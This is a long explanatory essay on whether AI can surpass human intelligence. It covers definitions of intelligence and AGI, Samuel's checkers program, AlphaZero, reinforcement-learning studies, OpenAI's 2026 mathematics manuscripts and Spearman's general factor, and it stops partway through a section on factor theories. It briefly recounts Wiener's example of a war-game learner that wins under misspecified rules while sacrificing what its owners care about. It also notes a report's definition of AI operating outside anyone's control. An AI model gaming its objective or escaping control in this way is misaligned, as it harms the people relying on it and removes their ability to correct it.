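# Can AI surpass human intelligence if it has only some of its dimensions?

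## What does the claim say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as learning, solving problems and making decisions. People in the field have long asked whether such systems could become more intelligent than their makers. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", which would outdo people in every intellectual activity and be the last invention they needed to make. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

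A common reply is that this cannot happen. A computer program, on this view, holds only what its programmers gave it. Human intelligence consists of many abilities, machines have a few of them, and the ones they lack leave people in charge. Step by step:

1. A program can do only what its programmers put into it.
2. Intelligence has many dimensions.
3. AI has only some of these dimensions.
4. The others are out of its reach.
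5. So AI cannot surpass human intelligence.
6. So the skills that only humans have keep people in control of AI.

A dimension of intelligence is a mental ability, such as memory or reasoning, that can be compared between two minds separately from their other abilities. A mind's ability profile is the set of its levels on all the dimensions.

Defenders of the argument rely on different steps. In *Artificial Intelligence For Dummies* (2018), Mueller and Massaron divide human intelligence into seven kinds. *The 7 Kinds of Intelligence* (2018), an article from the book, concludes that an AI "can never demonstrate" some of them and that humans "will always excel". The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that intelligence has no single scale, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence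 miss the point* (February 2026), Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, call human intelligence "social, embodied and collective" and the comparison with AI a category error, meaning that it compares things of different kinds.

Mueller and Massaron think step 5 is true. But if Kelly is right that the comparison has no meaning, then step 5, "AI cannot surpass human intelligence", is as meaningless as "AI will surpass human intelligence". Kelly also expects machines to exceed people on many dimensions, so he has little reason to accept step 4.

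### What "intelligence" means

Psychologists have never agreed on one definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared ten of their definitions and found these features in common: an agent, which is anything that perceives and acts, operates in an environment, has a goal that it may or may not reach, and has to learn because it does not fully know its surroundings beforehand. They condensed these features into a working definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not require any specific abilities. Memory, planning and other abilities count because they help an agent succeed, and Legg and Hutter add that success could also come from abilities that humans do not have.

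The psychologist Edwin Boring gave a much narrower definition in his 1923 essay *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant it as a starting point for rigorous discussion and warned that the everyday word covers far more. He gave the example of competent army surgeons who scored low on the army's intelligence tests, which measured something other than their knowledge and skill.

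The two definitions differ even more for machines. Legg and Hutter point out that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that people once considered hallmarks of intelligence but that are trivial for a computer. An IQ also only ranks a person relative to a group of other people. A machine's high test score is therefore weak evidence that it can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also object that tests reward familiarity and practice. That is a reason not to measure AI by exam results, but it doesn't undermine the definition by goals and environments.

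### The machines in question

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines narrow AI as AI that performs a single function at human level or better. DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, is a clear example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for AI that performs a variety of tasks, such as writing text, making images and operating a computer. The boundary between the two categories is disputed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* classifies the chatbot ChatGPT as narrow AI, while acknowledging that some researchers disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists GPT-5, one of the models that have powered ChatGPT, as general-purpose.

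ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, the network guesses what comes next in a stretch of text. An algorithm compares the guess with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Over an enormous amount of text, the network comes to represent patterns that nobody wrote down for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts these models, which learn from data, with conventional programs, which follow instructions that people wrote.

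Developers then train the model by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Given a mathematics problem, for instance, the model writes many attempts, a checking program or a human grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the moves that led to good attempts more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the prediction stage and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Anyone who defends step 1 therefore has to explain what "put in" covers, because programmers choose the network, the text and the scoring rule but do not write out the abilities that result.

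Developers and outside researchers compare systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it applies Boring's definition to machines and has the same weakness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, says that a sound test should keep its tasks private, so that the answers cannot have been in the system's training data. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education should do the same tasks under the same conditions, and a third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Even with these safeguards, a system's scores can differ from its usefulness in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results from pre-release tests often seem to overstate a system's practical value.

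Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Burnell and colleagues credit the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997, and to Shane Legg, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Definitions differ mostly over whom the machine has to match:

- Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mean the median human, on most cognitive tasks.
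- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mean a well-educated adult, across ten abilities that they derive from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard map of human mental abilities in psychology.
- *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records a much stricter target from the forecasting literature, under the name "top human-expert dominating AI": a system at least as good as the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

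Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a system to outperform large groups of experts. Their example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. This standard partly answers Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's objection that people compare AI with lone individuals when human achievement is collective, because it shows that AI can also be meaningfully compared with a group.

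### Three readings of "surpass"

"Surpass human intelligence" can mean that a machine beats people at one task. AI did this long ago, and the argument's defenders agree. Kelly calls the pocket calculator "a genius in math", and *The 7 Kinds of Intelligence* grants that an AI can become "quite smart" in a particular area. Step 5 would therefore be false if it used the phrase in this sense.

It can also mean that a machine is ahead overall, with its strengths and weaknesses weighed together. Here somebody has to choose the weights. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem, and their formal measure is one answer to it:

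$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent and $\mu$ for an environment, which includes a task and a rule for rewarding success. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. The measure scores any two agents on the same scale, however uneven their profiles, but nobody can compute the scores. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for direct use on real systems.

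Hendrycks and colleagues offer a cruder total that people can compute. They give each of their ten abilities a tenth of the score, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. The total doesn't show that the model got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Researchers call this kind of profile jagged, meaning that it is far above the human level on some dimensions and far below it on others.

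On the strictest reading, a machine surpasses human intelligence only if it shows dominance, which means being at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Burnell and colleagues outline a way to look for dominance by placing a system within the spread of human scores on each of ten mental faculties. A system could score above the median on all ten, or even at the 99th percentile on all ten. They would want further scrutiny even at the 99th percentile, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. When Kelly writes that "no one entity will do all we do better", he is denying dominance. That prediction could turn out wrong, unlike his other claim that the comparison means nothing.

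All three readings leave open which humans the machine has to beat. According to the summary in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme rates performance separately from generality, the breadth of tasks, so a system can be superhuman at a few tasks or mediocre at many. The performance grades rise from "emerging" to "superhuman" and refer to percentiles of human ability.

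### How the steps depend on each other

Step 3 describes machines at a particular date, so it applies to later machines only if step 4 is also true and the missing dimensions are permanently out of reach. *The 7 Kinds of Intelligence* gives as its reason that people do not truly understand these kinds of intelligence themselves. That reason depends on step 1, because programmers must understand an ability before they can write it in, but a system that learns abilities from data might acquire one that nobody can explain.

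Mind Matters (2023), a site for news and analysis on natural and artificial intelligence, reaches step 4 without step 1. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an idealised computer that can, given enough time, do anything a present-day computer can do. Today's computers therefore can't do anything that Turing's machine can't, and the site argues that Turing's machine can't produce consciousness, understanding, sentience or creativity. Computer scientists widely accept the part about Turing's machine matching present-day computers, but the premise that no computation could produce those four things is contested.

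Step 5 does not follow from steps 2 and 3. Even if intelligence has many dimensions and AI has only some of them now, a later system could acquire the rest. Adding step 4 does rule out dominance, because a single dimension closed to machines is enough to prevent it, but it does not by itself rule out a machine being ahead overall. Suppose a person scores 10 on each of ten dimensions, for a total of 100, and a machine scores 20 on eight of them and 0 on two, for a total of 160. To deny that the machine is ahead overall, one must hold that the two missing dimensions weigh more than the others, that scores on different dimensions do not add up, or that performance beyond the human level should add nothing to the score. Hendrycks and colleagues build the last of these into their score by letting each ability contribute at most 10%, so a machine with a gap in one ability can never reach 100%,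 however well it performs on the others. That suits a test for human-level breadth, but it cannot show that a machine with a gap is less intelligent than a person.

One can also accept something close to step 2 and still aim for superhuman machines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as "a collection of specialized capabilities" and proposes that AI researchers aim for systems that adapt rapidly to important tasks, including those outside the human domain.

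Step 6 moves from how able a machine is to who decides what it does. Control here means people's power to decide what AI systems do and to stop or change them. Step 6 does not follow from step 5, because a computer worm has no creativity or self-knowledge, yet its author may be unable to stop it. Step 6 could also hold even if step 5 were false. A chess program that outplays its owner still stops when the owner closes the window. Step 6 therefore needs a separate premise, that control depends on the abilities that machines lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It singles out autonomous operation as the relevant ability, which is not among the seven kinds of intelligence in the 2018 guide.

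## Can a program do more than its programmers put into it?

The idea that a program can do only what its programmers put into it is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

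Lovelace's claim did not limit the engine to numbers that somebody had already worked out. The same note explains how it could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, an endless sequence in which each new number depends on the earlier ones. Because 25 operation cards are enough for the whole sequence, the engine could in time have produced Bernoulli numbers that no person had ever calculated. In her view, though, it could not discover a mathematical relation for itself, so people had to know the method it carried out.

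Turing (1950) answered two versions of Lovelace's objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work is not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines often surprised him because he misjudged what would follow from his own instructions. He thought the opposite view came from assuming that a mind which knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to use its replies to predict how it would answer a new number.

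Someone who agrees with Lovelace could accept all of this, since a surprising answer can still come from a method that a person wrote. Turing's discussion of learning is a stronger reply. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years to write that much, even if they made no mistakes. He suggested writing a much simpler program instead, comparable to a child's mind, and then educating it, partly through reward and punishment signals that make the behaviour just before them more or less likely to recur. Reinforcement learning works on the same principle today. Turing recognised that a pupil who gets only rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than those signals carry, so he wanted the teacher to use a language as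 well.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, so he found it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The programmer does write the rules by which the machine learns, and Turing agreed that those rules never change. He compared them to the Constitution of the United States, under which lesser rules can change. But what the machine ends up doing also depends on its experience, which the programmer does not write.

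### Samuel's checkers program

Months before Turing's paper appeared, Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". In 1959, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

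The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not set how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad for the player. The program learned this by playing against itself, with one copy, Alpha, adjusting its weights after every move and another, Beta, keeping its weights fixed during each game. Alpha compared the score it had first given a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha lost repeatedly, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically.

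People who watched an early series of 28 games called the program a better-than-average player. It never came close to the best humans. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, beat it in all four of their games by mail. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a milestone that never lived up to its billing. But step 1 is about a program and its programmers, so it is enough that the program outplayed Samuel.

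The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, also rejected the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and his main example was checkers programs that learn. Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, a few months later. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", barring malfunctions. Any intentions a machine seems to have, he wrote, are those of its programmer or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

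Samuel and Wiener had different limits in mind, which helps explain a position that may seem odd for Samuel. Wiener meant limits of skill and understanding. He thought a program could play better than its designer, with tactics the designer did not foresee, and could finish its task before any human had worked out what it was doing. He allowed that people might in principle understand any machine eventually, but this could take generations. Samuel meant limits of purpose, because his program could not learn to reject the goal he had given it. It tried to capture pieces because he had given that feature a positive sign. He pointed out in 1959 that if he had reversed the sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces.

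Samuel (1981) still held this view two decades later, in draft comments on Wiener's work. He agreed with Wiener's earlier statement that the danger of machines does not lie in any independent will, and he thought Wiener's later fears largely unjustified. He also wrote that computers were taking over many tasks "formerly thought to [be] in man's domain". So he did not believe that a programmer's abilities limit a program's abilities. The claim that AI cannot surpass human intelligence requires such a limit, and Samuel's point about purposes does not establish one.

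### How self-play works

Samuel's program still relied on him for its list of features, and he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, did without such a list. Silver and colleagues described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). It began with the rules of the game and a neural network whose weights were random, and it saw no human games. Its training repeated the following steps:

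1. The network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move, and an estimate of who will win. At the start both are worthless.
2. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore possible continuations. Because the search looks at what would happen after each move, its choice is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays the chosen move, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules determine who has won.
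4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the choices of the search, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games, so the search improves too, and gives the network better choices to learn from.

In chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. It then played a thousand games against Stockfish, which was one of the strongest chess programs of the time and had long been far stronger than any human. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

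DeepMind's programmers could not have written this skill into the program, because no human had it. They supplied the rules, the search procedure, the design of the network and the instruction to win. The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, just as the axioms of arithmetic determine which large numbers are prime, but nobody can identify all the good moves by looking at the rules. The program found some of them by trying moves and recording what happened. Turing's point about consequences therefore applies to methods as well as answers, and I think it refutes Lovelace's version of the objection, at least for games.

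Games are an easy case, however. Unlike most human activities, chess always has a clear result, and a computer can simulate it perfectly and easily play it millions of times.

### Learning from human text

A language model instead learns to predict what people have written, so one might expect it to write about as well as they do and no better. Its limit would then be the skill of those writers rather than that of its programmers.

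Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small language models on records of chess games by weak human players, with no information about which moves were good. One model, trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 on the website Lichess, played at a level of about 1,500.

The explanation lies in a setting called the temperature, which controls how the model uses the probability it gives to every possible next move. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, so it reproduces the whole mixture of players, including their blunders. Its expected results are then an average over those players, which cannot be higher than the best player's results. At a temperature near zero, the model always picks the most likely move, which works like a vote. If one player blunders in a position where most of the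 others don't, the model doesn't copy the blunder.

The arithmetic is the same as for a jury. Suppose that 11 judges each get a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75$$

So the group is right about 75% of the time, although no member does better than 60%. With 101 such judges, the group would be right about 98% of the time.

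This depends on the errors being independent. If all 11 judges get the same questions wrong, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each judge. If everybody makes the same mistake on a fifth of the questions, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many judges there are. Even with independent errors, voting makes things worse when each judge is right only 40% of the time, because the majority of 11 is then right about 25% of the time. A model that averages over the people who wrote its training text will repeat whatever misconceptions most of them share.

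The chess experiment ran into a limit of this kind. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety in the players' moves, which left the vote less to correct. None of the models came near a grandmaster's level. Averaging can remove players' random mistakes, but it cannot produce a strong move that almost none of them would consider.

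A model can also surpass the people who wrote its training text by combining what different people know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu et al., 2025) studied this with simulated experts who each knew only part of a set of facts. When the training data was varied enough, a model could learn to rely on each expert in that expert's own area, and could combine facts that were split between experts. Real text offers many opportunities for this, since no author has read everything a large language model has been trained on.

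So a model is not strictly limited to the abilities of the people who wrote its training text, even the best of them. But it is hard to see how averaging and combining alone would take it far beyond what people collectively know. For that, it needs information from another source.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious way a language model might do more than people put into it. When a model attempts a mathematics problem and a program checks the answer, the model learns from whether the answer is right rather than from text a person wrote, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. Researchers disagree about how much this adds. Some think the model learns to do things it could not do before. Others think the training only brings out abilities the model already had.

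Yue and colleagues made the case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The choice of $k$ matters because it can change which model scores higher. Suppose the base model solves problem A on 30% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because the model now always uses the approach that works on problems like A. With one attempt at each, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

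Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had one attempt at a problem. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Given enough attempts, a base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems it could solve. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, mostly made a model more reliable at things it could already do.

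One reply is that their training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from five areas, including logic puzzles, with measures to stop it settling too early on one approach. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed to solve however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, and where it was already strong there was little or no gain when the models were allowed many attempts.

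Another reply is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Many of the competition problems in these studies have a whole number from 0 to 999 as their answer, so a random guesser has about a 23% chance of hitting it at least once in 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. On that measure, the trained model they tested on such problems stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the solutions by hand and found that the base models reached some hard answers by valid reasoning, so guessing does not explain all of their result.

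*The Invisible Leash* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the problems models could no longer solve after reinforcement learning usually outnumbered those they had become able to solve. Yuan and colleagues found a contrary case in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a model a set of simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two operations. The model could then also handle longer combinations it had not practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions did not have the same effect.

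I think reinforcement learning often only sharpens abilities a language model already has, but it can add new ones when the training is long and varied and the tasks require new combinations of skills. Most of this evidence comes from small models that academics can afford to train, so we can infer little from it about the much larger training runs at the leading companies.

It also matters less for step 1 than it may seem. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts any base model would produce any proof. Likewise, before training, AlphaZero's network moves at random and will play a perfect game once in an astronomically large number of games. In that sense AlphaZero's training also only "brought out" moves that the random network could already make, yet it turned a hopeless player into one that no human could beat. If training turns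 a one-in-a-million success into a routine one, the model has gained an ability for most purposes. Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, the ceiling they describe is what the base model can do in hundreds of attempts, not what its programmers or the people who wrote its training text can do.

### Open mathematical problems

A good test of whether a system can go beyond its sources is a problem that nobody has solved, because the system then has no solution to copy. Establishing that nobody has solved a problem is harder than it sounds. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists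 the problems, explained that "open" on the site only meant that he did not know of a solution.

A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI made a much larger claim by publishing 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results in fields from geometry to theoretical computer science. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a claimed answer to a question in the theory of operator algebras open since the 1940s.

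Mathematicians have checked only part of this. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warns that the rest may contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with noticing the error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

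A proof in Lean is strong evidence because the computer confirms that it establishes the statement as written in Lean. People still have to check that this statement means the same as the original problem, that nobody had proved it before, and that it is worth knowing. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology quoted by Infobae, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often the model succeeds or on what kinds of problem.

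The source of the ideas is also in some doubt. In September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). If the allegation is true, people other than the programmers supplied part of that solution.

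None of this gives much support to step 1. For the step to hold, all of the several hundred results would have to be wrong, already known or taken from somebody's unpublished work. That is very unlikely, because computers have verified the proofs of so many of them. The number and importance of the genuine discoveries will remain uncertain until mathematicians have read far more of the manuscripts.

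### What people still put in

Samuel's point about purposes still holds. People choose what a system should aim for, which data it learns from and what counts as success. They chose chess for AlphaZero, for example, and they choose the text that a language model is trained on. But these choices can now be less detailed. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the manuscripts, and suspect that the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, somebody at the company decided that the model should look for mathematical results.

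Choosing a goal is also different from getting what one wants. Wiener gave the example of a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It has to practise on a war game, because the number of real wars it would need to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what its owners want, the machine may find a policy that wins under those rules but sacrifices everything they care about, including the survival of their country.

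The example also shows where learning is weakest. Chess programs can learn from millions of games because each game takes little computation and has a clear result, and Lean can check whether a mathematical proof is valid. Much of what people do can't be checked this way. A teacher may not find out for years whether a lesson did any good, and a diplomat never learns what would have happened under a different treaty. Developers can ask people to grade such work, but then the system learns what the graders approve of, including the mistakes they share.

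OpenAI's manuscripts may show something similar. A computer can check their logic but not whether a reader will understand them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. Others were less harsh. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at did a better job of citing other people's work.

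AlphaZero's designers did not understand how to play chess at its level, so a lack of human understanding, the reason *The 7 Kinds of Intelligence* gives for step 4, does not have to prevent a program from gaining an ability. A better reason to expect slow progress on some abilities is that nobody has an easy and reliable way to tell when a system has got them right, though this feedback may improve.

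## Is human intelligence one ability or many?

Psychologists have studied the claim that intelligence has many dimensions more than any other part of the argument. If all human thinking depended on one central ability, a machine might need that ability to get far, and might become good at everything once it acquired it. If human abilities were entirely separate, it would be unsurprising for a machine to be excellent at mathematics and poor at conversation. Most psychologists who study test scores hold a view between these two.

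### Spearman's discovery

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported tests of 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. At a village school in Berkshire, he measured the smallest differences in pitch, brightness and weight that each child could detect. He compared the results with the child's reputation for cleverness in school and common sense outside it. At a preparatory school for Harrow, he used exam results instead of reputation, along with a pitch test and a ranking of the boys' musical ability.

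A correlation is a number that shows how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. Spearman found these correlations among the 22 preparatory-school boys who took music lessons:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
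| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The correlations between the test scores are all positive. Later researchers have found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in almost every varied set of mental tests given to a broad sample of people.

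Spearman also noticed that the numbers mostly shrink towards the right and towards the bottom of the table. A single shared factor would produce this pattern. Suppose each test $i$ has a loading $\lambda_i$, which is its correlation with the factor, and the tests have nothing else in common. Then the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

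For example, if the loadings were 0.95 for classics, 0.80 for English and 0.64 for music, the correlations would be 0.76 between classics and English, 0.61 between classics and music, and 0.51 between English and music. Spearman observed 0.78, 0.63 and 0.51.

In 1904 Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that whatever else each one needs is specific to it. Psychologists call the shared part the general factor, or g. Spearman initially left open what g was, but later came to think of it as "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*.

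Some of Spearman's claims went further than his data. After correcting for measurement error, he got correlations such as 1.01 and 1.04 between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the correction was too large, which easily happens with a few dozen children. He took the true value to be 1 and concluded that the common element in the two was identical. He was more careful about individuals, pointing out that a correlation is only a tendency and allows for cases like the best musician at the preparatory school, who was far from the top of the class.

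### How to extract a general factor

Researchers now use larger samples and computers, but the method is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose many people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The correlations form a matrix, with a 1 wherever a test meets itself:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

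Variance measures how widely scores are spread. If each test has a variance of 1, the four together have a variance of 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that spreads people out the most, when the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is a number by which the matrix multiplies some particular list of weights without changing their proportions. The four tests are alike here, so they get equal weights:

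$$R \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = 2.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row sums to $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5$, so the first eigenvalue is 2.5, and the first component accounts for $2.5/4 = 62.5\%$ of the variance. The other three account for 12.5% each.

That figure overstates how much the tests have in common. With $n$ tests that all correlate at $r$, the first eigenvalue is $1 + (n-1)r$. Even if the four tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 25% of the variance, and weak correlations of 0.2 would raise the first component's share to 40%. A principal component also absorbs some of the variance specific to each test, whereas a factor in Spearman's sense includes only what the tests share. In this example, each test's loading on such a factor would be $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, and the factor would account for 50% of the variance.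 Floyd (2009) notes that principal components tend to inflate such estimates and can make a set of tests look as if they all share something when some of them barely correlate.

The calculation shows that one total can summarise much of how people differ on the four tests, but the tests aren't interchangeable. If scores follow the usual bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.5, a third of the people who are above average on one are below average on the other. The calculation also doesn't explain why the tests correlate.

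The size of the general factor also depends on who takes the tests. Experiments at Columbia University had found an average correlation of only 0.06 between students' course marks and their results on mental tests. Spearman replied that a university selects able people, who are more alike than schoolchildren, and this shrinks the correlations. (He also complained that the examiners had 45 minutes to give 22 tests, measure each student's head and write down the shape of his nose.)

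### From Thurstone to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Different sets of factors can explain the same correlations equally well. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone looked for the set in which each test depended on as few factors as possible. He identified seven "primary mental abilities": understanding words, producing words fluently, arithmetic, picturing objects in space, memory, speed of perception, and reasoning. At first he saw no need for a general factor, but he had tested university students, the kind of group in which Spearman expected weak correlations. When Thurstone later tested schoolchildren, the primary abilities correlated with each other, and he accepted that a general factor could lie behind them.

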